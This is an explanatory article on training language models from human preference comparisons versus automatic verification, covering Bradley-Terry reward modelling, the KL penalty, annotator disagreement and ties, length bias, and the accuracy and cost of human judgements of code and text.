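# Human preference comparisons on tasks with correct answers: annotator disagreement, length bias, cost, and the alternative of verification

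## How comparisons and checks become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements about which of its answers are better. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a newer method, replaces the human judgement with an automatic check, such as a program that compares the answer with a known result or runs the tests that a piece of code must pass. Both methods turn an answer into a number, the reward, and adjust the model so that high-reward answers become more likely.

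Poems can really only be judged by human preference. Mathematics, code and factual questions can also be judged by checking the answer, because they have a ground truth, a standard of correctness that does not depend on the judge's tastes. The two methods can reward different answers to the same question, even a simple factual one.

When did Apollo 11 land on the Moon? The lunar module touched down on 20 July 1969 at 20:17 UTC. So "July 1969" is a correct answer, and "20 July 1969, 20:17 UTC" is also correct and pins the event down much further. "21 July 1969, 20:17 UTC" looks every bit as careful and is wrong by a day. (It is an easy slip, since Neil Armstrong stepped onto the surface in the small hours of 21 July, UTC.)

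### From a comparison to a reward

Suppose a model has produced the two correct answers. An annotator, typically a paid contractor, reads the question and both answers and picks the one with the time in it. This produces one preference pair, which consists of the prompt, the two answers, and a label recording which answer the annotator preferred. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, an early and influential RLHF model. Collecting pairs one by one is slow, so the contractors ranked between four and nine answers at once. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs.

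Interfaces differ in whether they allow a tie. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his online textbook on RLHF, Lambert describes an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work. The scale has no midpoint, so an annotator who thinks both answers are fine still has to favor one. Training then reduced these graded judgements to "chosen" and "rejected".

A preference pair doesn't record whether either answer is true. The chosen answer only has to be better than the other, as Lambert points out, and both may be right or both wrong. An annotator could sensibly choose the mistaken "21 July 1969, 20:17 UTC" over "1972". Even when the label favours the correct answer, it doesn't record why the annotator chose it. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reproduce a pair from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many models. Someone asked who the South African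 president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma"; another correctly named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised the user to check recent sources. The annotator preferred the second answer, which was correct, longer and more cautious, but the label doesn't show which of these qualities led to the choice.

The next step is to fit a reward model to many such pairs. This is usually a language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number, a score r for any answer to any prompt. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, connects the scores to the labels:

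P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) likens this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts who will win.

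The predicted preference between two answers depends only on the difference between their scores. Adding ten points to every score would not change any prediction, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of the scores, and no particular score means "correct". If all the answers to a question are wrong, one of them still ranks highest.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed labels probable. For each pair, the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

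loss = −log P(chosen preferred to rejected)

The loss is 0.69 when the two answers have equal scores, 0.31 when the chosen answer leads by one point, and 1.31 when it trails by one point. Each label changes the scores in proportion to the probability the model had given to the opposite label, so a label that contradicts a confident prediction changes them most. Christiano and colleagues let people mark two options as equally good and counted this as half a label for each option, which makes the loss smallest when the scores are equal. They also assumed that a person answers at random a tenth of the time, because people make mistakes even when one option is plainly better.

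The reward model is meant to score answers that nobody has labelled, so it has to rely on features that were associated with being chosen. In the Apollo pair, the chosen answer includes a day and a time, but it also has more digits and more words. Giving a higher score for any of these features would lower the loss on that pair, so the model can only learn to distinguish between them from other pairs.

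RLHF proper begins once the reward model exists. The language model under training, now called the policy, writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left alone, this tends to go wrong, so each answer also pays a penalty for straying from the model that training started with:

reward = r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

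Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, π is the policy's probability of giving that answer, and π_ref is the starting model's. If the policy has become ten times as likely as the starting model to give some answer, and β is 0.1, the answer loses 0.23 points. The log ratio averaged over the policy's own answers is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, so the term is called the "KL penalty". Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for it: the reward model is accurate only on answers similar to those it was trained on, and without a penalty the policy can end up giving only a few high-scoring answers. The penalty depends on how far the policy has moved from the starting model, regardless of whether its answers are correct. If the starting model gave 20 July and 21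 July equal probability, the penalty for moving towards the wrong date is the same as for moving towards the right one.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It uses β times the log ratio above as the answer's score in the Bradley-Terry formula. The labels are the same, so any problems with them remain.

### From a check to a reward

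Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps most of this training setup but gets the reward from a different source. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open models, introduced the name. Its method keeps the KL penalty but replaces the reward model with a verifier, a procedure that checks an answer against ground truth.

On a school arithmetic problem, the policy writes out its working and ends with a number. A program extracts that number and compares it with the answer in the dataset. The reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. (*Tulu 3* uses 10 instead of 1, which only changes the weight of the reward against the KL penalty.) The program has to be able to find the answer, so *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a Chinese model that learned mathematics and coding largely this way, had during training to put its final answer in a fixed format, such as a box. It received a separate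 reward for following the format.

Suppose a verifier that can read dates scores the Apollo answers against the reference answer "20 July 1969". The answer with the right day and the time scores 1, and the one with the wrong day scores 0, however precise it looks. Some verifier mistakes come from how the rule is written. A strict match gives "July 1969" a 0 although it is true, while a rule that accepts any period containing the landing gives it a 1.

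Under the more lenient rule, both correct answers earn 1, so the reward doesn't train the policy to prefer either. A reward model would almost always score one of them higher. The choice between the two methods depends in large part on whether that extra ranking is useful information or just somebody's taste.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, notes that a program returns the same result every time and costs next to nothing to run. Using a program also avoids serving a second model. The guide recommends making a task verifiable if at all possible.

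### Why comparisons became the standard

Although checks are cheap and consistent, the field started with comparisons, partly because comparing is easier than scoring. To train agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games, Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of video clips one or two seconds long. People found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently, and took three to five seconds over a typical pair. On the robot tasks, a reward model trained on comparisons also worked much better than one trained to predict scores, but on the Atari games neither was consistently better.

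In theory, scores hold at least as much information as comparisons, since a comparison can be derived from two scores but not the reverse. Noise undermines this advantage. Some people mark more generously than others, and the same person's standards may drift over an afternoon. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) found in experiments on a variety of tasks that a single score was often much noisier than a single comparison. It concluded that comparisons are better provided their own noise is low enough.

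Watching two clips side by side helps people see which robot is walking better. On a factual question, such as whether an event happened on 20 July or 21 July, seeing both answers doesn't help an annotator who neither knows the date nor looks it up.

The other reason is that most of what people wanted from these models had no correct answer to check against. Ouyang and colleagues report that open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57% of the requests from InstructGPT's customers, while classification and question answering made up about 18%. A method that needed a verifier would not have worked on most of these requests. People can also often tell a good answer from a bad one even when they could not have written the good one, and comparisons make use of this ability.

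### What a check can cover

Tasks with correct answers differ in how much of them a program can check. Some have one correct answer, such as a sum or a date, and the verifier can match answers if it allows for different ways of writing the same thing (0.5 and 1/2, or 20/7/1969 and July 20, 1969). But even a question about a single fact can have several true answers that differ in precision, as the Apollo example shows.

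Other tasks have many correct outputs. Thousands of different programs sort a list properly, and a theorem may have several very different proofs. Matching against one reference would reject nearly all of them, so the verifier has to test whether an output has the required property. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the usual tools: unit tests, which run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results, and proof checkers such as Lean and Isabelle, which confirm that every step follows. There are also many accurate ways to describe a photograph or explain what a function does, but these descriptions are harder to verify. A program can look for particular facts, but this doesn't establish whether the rest of the description is true or whether those facts were the important ones.

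Some tasks are only partly checkable. Lambert gives the example of a short poem about a goldfish in which each sentence must start with the letter g. A few lines of code can check the letters, but not whether the poem is good. Similarly, code can check the final number in a maths tutor's reply, but not whether the explanation helps the student. One response is to have another language model score the reply on a mixture of criteria. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes this mixture as combining objective criteria, such as a correct reply, with subjective ones, such as clear reasoning. The subjective part then relies on a learned judgement again.

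### Length, verbosity and specificity

When two answers are both correct, it matters whether they differ in length, specificity, or verbosity, which are easy to confuse. Length is the number of words, specificity is how precisely an answer states the facts, and verbosity is length that adds no needed information.

| Answer | Words | Correct? | How far it narrows down the landing |
|---|---|---|---|
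| July 1969 | 2 | Yes | To a month |
| 20 July 1969, 20:17 UTC | 5 | Yes | To a minute |
| 21 July 1969, 20:17 UTC | 5 | No | To a minute, on the wrong day |
| Apollo 11, which was a truly historic mission, landed on the Moon in July 1969 | 15 | Yes | To a month |

The last answer is more than seven times as long as the first and no more specific. "20 July 1969, 20:17 UTC" is only three words longer than "July 1969", but it picks out one minute from the 44,640 in that month. Unlike padding, specificity also adds a risk of error, because an answer that rules out more possibilities is more likely to rule out the true one. An annotator who rewards precision without checking it will rate the third row as highly as the second.

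Whether extra detail counts as verbosity depends on what the person asking needs. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert uses a teaching example, not data, in which an annotator compares two answers to a question about the capital of France. One is "Paris." and the other also mentions the Eiffel Tower and says since when the city has been the capital. The annotator chooses the longer one. The extra detail doesn't help identify the capital, and a traveller filling in a form has no use for it, but a schoolchild writing an essay might. So a preference for longer answers is not automatically a mistake. Length bias is the narrower fault of scoring answers of equal quality by their length.

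On tasks with correct answers, training on comparisons has three weaknesses. Annotators disagree about which of two equally correct answers is better, and the reward model has to learn from the conflicting labels. Reward models can learn to reward length itself, which trains the policy to write longer answers even when the extra text adds nothing. Labels that reliably separate right answers from wrong ones are also slow and expensive to get, because somebody has to work out the right answer.

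## When annotators disagree about two correct answers

Developers commonly make preference pairs by sampling the same model twice on one prompt. A label can separate right from wrong only if the pair is mixed, meaning one answer is correct and the other is wrong. The share of mixed pairs depends on how often the model is already correct. If it answers a question correctly with probability p, and its samples are independent, both answers are correct with probability p², both are wrong with probability (1 − p)², and the pair is mixed with probability 2p(1 − p).

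| Chance that an answer is correct | Both correct | Mixed | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 18% | 81% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 90% | 81% | 18% | 1% |
| 99% | 98% | 2% | 0.01% |

Mixed pairs, with one correct and one incorrect answer, are most common when the model is right half the time. At 90% accuracy, about four pairs in five contain two correct answers, so correctness can't decide most of the comparisons annotators make. Ranking longer lists has the same problem. If eight of nine answers are right, 28 of the 36 pairs contain two correct answers and the other 8 are mixed.

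The share of mixed pairs falls further when questions vary in difficulty. Suppose a model always gets 80% of the questions right and gets the other 20% right half the time. Its overall accuracy is still 90%, but only the hard questions can produce mixed pairs, so mixed pairs make up 10% of all pairs instead of 18%.

When both answers are correct and the annotator has to choose, the label can only reward qualities other than correctness, such as style or specificity. A developer may well want to reward those qualities if annotators agree on what they like. If two solutions to an equation both end in the wrong number, an annotator may still pick the one with tidier working, and the reward model learns to score tidy working higher whether or not the answer is right.

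### From a split vote to a score gap

Suppose 60% of annotators prefer the Apollo 11 answer "20 July 1969, 20:17 UTC" to "July 1969", which is also correct. A reward model trained on every individual label minimizes its loss by predicting a 60% preference. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this corresponds to a score gap of ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41.

Developers often collect several labels per pair and keep only the majority choice, which *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes as standard practice. Suppose each annotator has a 60% chance of choosing the more precise answer. With three annotators, the majority favours that answer if all three choose it (probability 0.216) or exactly two do (0.432), for a total of 64.8%. The score gap that fits this rate is ln(0.648/0.352) = 0.61. With five annotators, the majority favours it 68.3% of the time and the gap is 0.77. Each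 extra pair of annotators makes the same weak preference look stronger.

Majority voting works well when one answer is right and most annotators can recognize it. If nine in ten annotators know that the landing was on 20 July, a majority vote of three picks the right date 97.2% of the time, compared with 90% for a single annotator. But voting treats dissenting labels as mistakes, which is reasonable for many pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer but a poor assumption when both answers are correct.

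Training the policy can then exaggerate the preference much more than voting does. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) gives the formula for the policy that maximises reward minus the KL penalty. Its probability for each answer is the starting model's probability multiplied by exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. With β = 0.1, a reward gap of 0.41 multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by about 58. A policy that initially gave the two Apollo answers equally often would then give the precise one 98% of the time, or 99.8% with the majority-vote gap of 0.61. It would keep the annotators' 60/40 split only with β = 1. Real training runs move the policy towards this optimum but don't reach it.

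### Letting annotators call a tie

If the interface allows ties, the developer has to decide what to do with them, since the Bradley-Terry formula has no third outcome. The developer can discard them or, as Christiano and colleagues did, count each tie as half a vote for each answer.

Statisticians have also extended the formula itself. The variant that Rao and Kupper published in 1967 adds a threshold t, which the model learns from the data:

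P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B − t)))

P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_B − r_A − t)))

P(tie) = whatever probability remains

People are now more likely than not to choose an answer only if its score leads by more than t. If t = 1 and the scores are equal, each answer wins 27% of the time and 46% of the judgements are ties. Setting t to zero restores the original formula. Davidson's 1970 variant instead gives ties their own weight, which is largest relative to the other two outcomes when the scores are equal.

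The scores depend a lot on how a developer treats ties. Suppose that 30 of 100 annotators prefer the Apollo answer with the time, 20 prefer "July 1969", and 50 call a tie. Discarding the ties leaves a 60/40 split and a score gap of 0.41, as if only 50 people had voted. Counting each tie as half a vote for each answer gives a 55/45 split and a gap of 0.20. The Rao-Kupper model fits all three percentages with a gap of 0.27 and a tie threshold of 1.12.

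Letting annotators mark ties creates other problems. Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, left out a neutral option because people drift towards it. A tie can also mean that both answers are good, that both are bad, or that the annotator couldn't tell. If only one answer is correct and the annotator can't tell which, a tie label pulls together two scores that should be far apart. This happens, for example, when someone who doesn't know the date marks 20 July and 21 July as a tie.

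### How often people disagree, and over what

Most preference datasets publish one label per pair, so readers can't see whether annotators disagreed. Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual labels for two datasets and looked for diverging preferences, meaning pairs on which annotators chose opposite answers. They excluded pairs on which every annotator reported only a tie or a slight preference.

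In MultiPref, four annotators compared the answers in each of 10,000 pairs and could call a tie. In HelpSteer2, which has 12,000 pairs, three to five annotators scored each answer separately for helpfulness, from 1 to 5, and the researchers derived preferences from the differences. They counted a difference of one point as slight and two or more as significant. Preferences diverged on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. A version of kappa that counts large disagreements more heavily was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

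A pair counts toward the 39% if even one of its four annotators dissents, so opinion was not necessarily evenly divided on that many pairs. If 90% of all annotators would prefer the same answer, a random group of four still contains at least one dissenter about 34% of the time. A stricter count includes only pairs on which some annotators significantly preferred one answer and others significantly preferred the other. These made up 11% of MultiPref and 15% of HelpSteer2.

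Zhang and colleagues read disputed pairs and sorted the causes of disagreement by hand into ten categories, and a pair could fall into several.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified task | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors, including made-up facts | 14% | 24% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |

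The remaining four categories concern refusals. The verbosity category covers disagreement about how much detail or explanation an answer should give, or how many examples. One MultiPref prompt asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer discussed factors to consider in 356 words, the other was 53 words long, and annotators disagreed about which was better. So even if annotators prefer longer answers on average, individual annotators differ in how long they want an answer to be.

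Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual tastes rather than mistakes. The percentages support this, but they are somewhat uncertain. The researchers inferred the annotators' reasons from the texts, and when three of the researchers independently classified 50 new pairs from each dataset, their agreement on the full set of causes was only moderate (kappa of 0.59 and 0.58). Errors were also involved in up to a quarter of the disagreements. Annotators may miss an error, or notice it and consider it unimportant.

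The study has two limits for tasks with correct answers. It has no category for specificity, so a dispute over the Apollo answers would probably go under verbosity, complexity or an underspecified task, since the question doesn't state how exact a date the user wants. Its prompts are also mostly open-ended requests from real users. One exception among the published examples is "Three x 9 minus s3v3n EQ-uals ??", which works out to 20. One model claimed the expression couldn't be evaluated and another offered an interpretation, and annotators still disagreed about which was better.

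### How reward models score disputed pairs

If annotators disagree about a pair, a good reward model should give the two answers similar scores. Zhang and colleagues trained several reward models on top of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open language model, and tested them on 500 unseen pairs from each dataset.

One kind of model predicted the 1-to-5 helpfulness scores of HelpSteer2 directly. When trained on aggregated labels, it scored the two answers almost as far apart when annotators disagreed about which was better as when they agreed. The average difference was 1.57 points where annotators agreed on a winner and 1.22 points where their preferences diverged. It was 1.34 points on pairs with significant preferences in both directions.

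Pairs that most annotators had called a tie also got a winner. On MultiPref, a Bradley-Terry model trained on majority labels gave the higher-scoring answer in these pairs an average 66% chance of winning, against 79% where annotators agreed on a preference. Training on every individual label lowered the figures to 58% and 67%. That is the direction the majority-vote arithmetic predicts. (Since the calculation always takes the model's own favourite, the figure cannot fall below 50%.)

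Keeping all the labels made the scores less extreme but didn't help the model detect disagreement, because a Bradley-Terry model gives each answer only one score. Two answers can have equal scores because annotators are indifferent between them, or because half strongly prefer one and half strongly prefer the other.

Zhang and colleagues therefore trained distributional reward models, which predict the spread of opinion as well as the average. Their main version predicts a mean and a variance for each answer and treats each annotator's unstated score as a draw from a bell curve. The difference between two answers' scores also follows a bell curve. A difference within 0.5 points counts as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. Training adjusts the means and variances to bring the predicted share of each label close to its share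 among the annotators' labels.

Suppose the precise Apollo answer has a mean score 0.3 higher than the vague one. If both answers have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the scores vary independently, the model predicts that 76% of annotators will call a tie. With a standard deviation of 1, it predicts that only 27% will call a tie, 20% will significantly prefer the precise answer, and 10% will significantly prefer the vague one. The same average gap can therefore mean that most annotators see little difference between the answers or that they disagree strongly.

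The table below gives the results for MultiPref and then HelpSteer2. Detection is a score for telling strongly disputed pairs from agreed ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Reward model | Predicts annotators' choices | Detection of disputed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% / 68.3% | 0.458 / 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 64.8% / 67.8% | 0.438 / 0.489 |
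| Mean and variance | 66.4% / 68.4% | 0.615 / 0.582 |
| Full distribution over scores 1 to 5 | not applicable / 65.9% | not applicable / 0.648 |

The Bradley-Terry models did slightly worse than guessing at detecting disputed pairs, so a small gap between two answers' scores was no sign that annotators disagreed. The mean-and-variance model predicted annotators' choices just as well and detected disputes better, but its detection score of 0.615 is still modest. Given one disputed pair and one agreed pair, it would identify the disputed one about 62% of the time. That might be enough to choose which pairs should get more annotators, but discarding pairs automatically would lose many good ones.

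Using a language model judge didn't solve the problem either. On MultiPref, it named a winner about as often when people disagreed (73.8% of pairs) as when they agreed (73.1%).

### Summaries and code

Summaries are closer to checkable tasks because a summary can misstate its source, but a text has many accurate summaries. In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) describe two summaries from a dataset of summarized online posts. Both conveyed that the writer was planning a road trip across the US and couldn't decide between childhood haunts and new places. Eleven annotators preferred one summary and eleven preferred the other. On a different pair, all 22 chose the same summary.

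Gooding and Mansoor report that the researchers behind the dataset agreed with each other only about 65% of the time when comparing two outputs of the same policy, where chance would give 50%. Agreement rose to about 80% when they compared a model's summary with a human-written one. After discussing the comparisons, they agreed about 95% of the time, which suggests that many of their first judgements weren't firm preferences, though people can also agree out of politeness.

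To see how agreement affects training, Gooding and Mansoor trained reward models on four sets of 2,000 comparisons: one with the highest annotator agreement, one with the lowest, one with a spread of agreement levels and one chosen at random. The model trained on the spread was best at predicting unseen human choices, and the low-agreement model was clearly the worst. But the order changed when they compared the models' scores with experts' ratings of factual consistency, meaning whether a summary matched its source. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match in ranking and 0 is no relation, the result was 0.75 for the high-agreement model, 0.69 for the random one, 0.35 for the spread one and 0.29 for the low-agreement one.

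The data that was best for predicting general preferences was poor for predicting factual accuracy. One plausible explanation is that annotators agree more when one answer has a visible factual mistake, so high-agreement pairs contain more information about accuracy. The experiment doesn't test this directly, and it covers only one summarisation dataset. Still, a developer who cares mainly about correctness shouldn't assume that adding close, contested pairs will help.

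Mokhova and colleagues come closer to the case of two correct answers. They assembled 2,944 pairs of Python programs, each pair solving the same problem, and had 73 experts with software engineering backgrounds choose between them. The programs in each pair differed in one of four ways: how heavily they were commented, how far they were broken into separate functions, how much computation they needed, or how readable they were. Three experts rated each pair from 0 (strongly prefer the first) to 5 (strongly prefer the second).

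On average, two experts' ratings of the same pair differed by 1.74 points. The average difference was largest for commenting (1.93) and smallest for readability (1.49). Two ratings picked at random from the six options would differ by 1.94 on average. Disagreement over commenting therefore looks close to chance, though the comparison is rough because the experts didn't use all six options equally often. The average also mixes disagreement about which program is better with disagreement about how much better it is. Ratings of 2 and 3 favour opposite programs but differ by one point, while ratings of 3 and 5 favour the same program but differ by two.

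The study's value here depends on whether both programs in a pair are correct. For commenting and modularity, about half the dataset, the researchers had a language model write a contrasting version of an existing program, then ran both and compared the outputs. About 14% didn't match at first. After reading these by hand, the researchers attributed the differences to random test values and minor formatting, and kept all the pairs. The comparison shows that the new version behaves like the original, but it doesn't detect bugs carried over from the original. In the paper's own example, a function that generates Fibonacci numbers, the original version crashes if the input is 0.

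The other half of the dataset pairs human-written programs from public repositories, and Mokhova and colleagues report no comparable run for these. The programs in some pairs don't do the same job. One problem asks the program to find and reconstruct the longest common subsequence of two strings, but as one expert pointed out, the slower program doesn't reconstruct anything. Another asks the program to choose items for a knapsack and return both the items and their total value, but the faster program returns only the value. An expert who marks these programs down is objecting to an incomplete solution rather than expressing a personal preference.

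The commenting and modularity pairs are therefore better evidence that competent people disagree about equally correct answers. Part of the difference in the complexity pairs can be checked by timing the two programs on large inputs, though whether speed matters for the job is still a matter of judgement. Mokhova and colleagues first surveyed 25 working programmers, who reported that project and company requirements influence all four qualities. The annotators were shown a problem and two programs but no project, so each had to imagine one.

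### The same annotator, asked twice

Annotators also disagree with their own earlier judgments. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember facts about their users, had people compare answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Ten of them came back three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 74% for preferences they had first marked as strong and 59% for slight ones.

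With so few repeats, the 68% has a margin of error of about 11 points either way, and the gap between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. If someone picks their favoured answer with probability q each time, they repeat their choice with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is 68% when q is 0.8. Two people with the same tastes and the same inconsistency would therefore also agree only 68% of the time, so some of the apparent difference between people may come from each person's own inconsistency.

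People may be more consistent about dates or code than about personalised chat, which isn't a checkable task, but there is a general reason to expect them to waver when answers are close in quality. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) models a label as correct when it picks the answer with the higher true value. In this model, the chance of a correct label depends on the annotator's ability and on how far apart the answers are in value. In the paper's worked cases, the share of correct labels rises from 67% to 84% as ability or the typical gap between answers grows. For two equally correct answers, the share is often near the bottom of this range. If the answers have the same true value, neither label is correct and the choice is arbitrary.

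Developers could drop slight preferences, as *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did when it tested its models. This left 291 of the 673 untied judgements, so more than half went unused.

### Opposite tastes in one dataset

Collecting more labels averages out noise but not differences in taste, and pooling labels from people with different tastes can produce a policy that suits nobody. Dumoulin and colleagues illustrate this with two simulated coffee drinkers, one who likes iced coffee and one who likes it hot. When offered iced or lukewarm coffee, the first chooses iced and the second chooses lukewarm, which is closer to hot. When offered hot or lukewarm, the first chooses lukewarm and the second chooses hot. If their votes are pooled with no record of who cast them, lukewarm coffee looks about as good as either favourite, and the trained model serves it to both.

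The same thing happened with text. Dumoulin and colleagues simulated one annotator who favoured sentences of up to 20 tokens (roughly, words or parts of words) and another who favoured sentences of 30 to 50 tokens. A model trained on their pooled choices wrote medium-length sentences far more often than either annotator's ideal would suggest. When a single simulated annotator liked both short and long sentences, the trained model correctly produced both and avoided medium-length ones. So the problem came from treating two annotators as one person, rather than from the variety of lengths they liked.

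All these annotators were synthetic, with tastes much more sharply opposed than most people's. Compromise also isn't always bad. Someone who wants "July 1969" and someone who wants the exact minute would probably both accept "20 July 1969". A moderate number of code comments might be a sensible compromise or might irritate everyone, depending on the project. Dumoulin and colleagues separated the two simulated coffee drinkers without knowing who had cast which vote, but the same approach failed on the text experiment. Recording annotator identities when collecting labels is much easier than reconstructing them afterwards.

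### Whether to model the disagreement

One reply is that disagreement is useful information about users, so developers should model it instead of removing it. Pyatkin, who also co-wrote *Diverging Preferences*, argued in a July 2025 machine learning workshop talk, *The Limits of Preferences*, that annotators often diverge because they hold different viewpoints, not because they make errors. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who reports feeling tired and having trouble concentrating. Annotators might choose different answers because they rank accuracy, referral to a doctor and reassurance in different orders, and a single winning label doesn't show this disagreement about priorities.

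The reply is right about many pairs of correct answers. If some programmers want extensive comments and others want few, a coding assistant should learn that both kinds of user exist and find out which one it is working for. Averaging their votes would hide this difference. When annotators disagree because context is missing, such as how exact a date the user needs, their disagreement shows that the prompt was unclear. The assistant may then need to ask a clarifying question or give an answer that works for either purpose.

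But not every disagreement reflects a considered viewpoint. Buyl and colleagues found that annotators in two datasets about harmlessness and safety often used their discretion arbitrarily. This finding and the inconsistency in the repeat judgements suggest that a model trained to reproduce every disagreement between annotators will reproduce a fair amount of noise. A developer could estimate how much by having the same annotators judge some pairs again.

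The reply fails altogether on mixed pairs. If annotators vote 60 to 40 for 20 July over 21 July as the date of the Moon landing, the 40% have the date wrong. A distributional reward model would still record the split as diversity of opinion, because the labels alone don't show whether people differ in taste or in knowledge. Where ground truth exists, a developer can check both answers first, settle the mixed pairs by correctness, and model disagreement only among the correct answers.

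## How accurate human judgements of correctness are, and what they cost

To settle mixed pairs by correctness, a developer has to find out which answer is right. When no program can check, people have to, and their accuracy depends on how much time, expertise and help they get. All three cost money, so the developer has to consider accuracy and cost together.

### Choosing between working and broken code

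Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, measured both the accuracy and the cost of human judgements. Their benchmark, CodePrefBench, includes 1,219 pairs of Python programs in which one program is better by an objective standard. In 660 pairs, one program is correct and the other fails a thorough set of tests. In 352, both work but one needs fewer processor instructions. In the remaining 207, only one has a security hole that an automatic code analyser can detect.

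Eighteen software developers, nearly all with more than two years' experience, judged the pairs. Three of them judged each pair, and the majority view counted as the answer. One program in each pair was always better, so a tie was always a mistake, but the benchmark scored it as half a point, the average score for a coin flip. The paper reports the scores and how often the developers were undecided, which is enough to calculate the shares of right and wrong choices.

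| Standard | Score | Right | Undecided | Wrong | Minutes per developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 84.9% | 75.5% | 18.8% | 5.7% | 6.8 |
| Efficiency | 74.9% | 69.6% | 10.6% | 19.8% | about 9 |
| Security | 59.7% | 22.7% | 73.9% | 3.4% | about 9 |

On correctness, when the developers chose between a working program and a broken one, they were right 93% of the time. Most of the lost points came from pairs they couldn't decide. On efficiency, they chose more often and were wrong about one pair in five. On security, they mostly saw no difference between a safe program and a vulnerable one. According to the paper's abstract, 15.1% to 40.3% of tasks remained unsolved, but this counts half the ties as solved. If every tie counts as a failure, the range is about 24% to 77%.

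The developers didn't notice how badly they were doing on security. They never rated their confidence "low" on any of the three standards. For security, 81% of their ratings were "high" and the rest were "very high". They were less confident about efficiency, where they scored much better. A project that rechecked only low-confidence labels would have rechecked none of theirs.

Human labels in ordinary preference data are probably less accurate than 84.9%. Liu, Nguyen and colleagues kept only clear-cut pairs, and the programs solve short exercises. In each correctness pair, a person wrote the correct program and a language model wrote the broken one, so differences in style may have helped annotators tell which was correct. This is less likely when both answers come from one model.

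Every language model in the study did worse than the developers on correctness. The best, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, scored 68.9%, and several small models scored about 50%, no better than guessing. The best models did better than the developers on the other two standards. Mistral Large 2, for example, scored 81.2% on efficiency and 99.5% on security.

These models date from 2024, and newer models that reason at length before answering judge code much better. In *CodeJudgeBench* (2025), models that didn't reason this way, including Claude 3.5, picked the correct code less than 60% of the time. Reasoning models did clearly better, and one with only 8 billion parameters beat a 70-billion-parameter model built for judging. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results on JudgeBench, another set of pairs with known correct answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3% on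 the coding pairs, close to its 65.8% on CodePrefBench, while OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini got every pair right at its highest effort setting.

There are only 42 of those coding pairs, and neither benchmark tested people. But o3-mini is an early-2025 model, so people probably no longer outperform models on short programming problems. Its score on JudgeBench's knowledge questions was much lower, at 67.5%. Those questions can depend on facts such as dates, which a model can't work out by reasoning if it never learned them, whereas it can work through a program line by line.

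### Confident wording and short deadlines

Annotators who judge prose have to look up each claim because they can't run tests on it, and it is much easier to go by how the answer sounds. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) studied how this affects ratings. They showed crowdworkers news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. One group rated overall quality from 1 to 5, and another marked whether each text had any of ten kinds of error.

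Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality rating most. Factual errors and misstatements of the request lowered it much less, so the ratings were only a weak measure of truth. Workers also agreed least about factual errors, with an agreement score of 0.64, compared with 0.94 for refusals, where 1 is perfect agreement.

To check that workers were paying attention, Hosking and colleagues sometimes included an answer to a different prompt. Workers rated it below the answer beside it over 97% of the time, so they passed the check. But they also marked these mismatched answers as less factual, although the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. Seeing one fault in an answer apparently made them more likely to believe it was also false.

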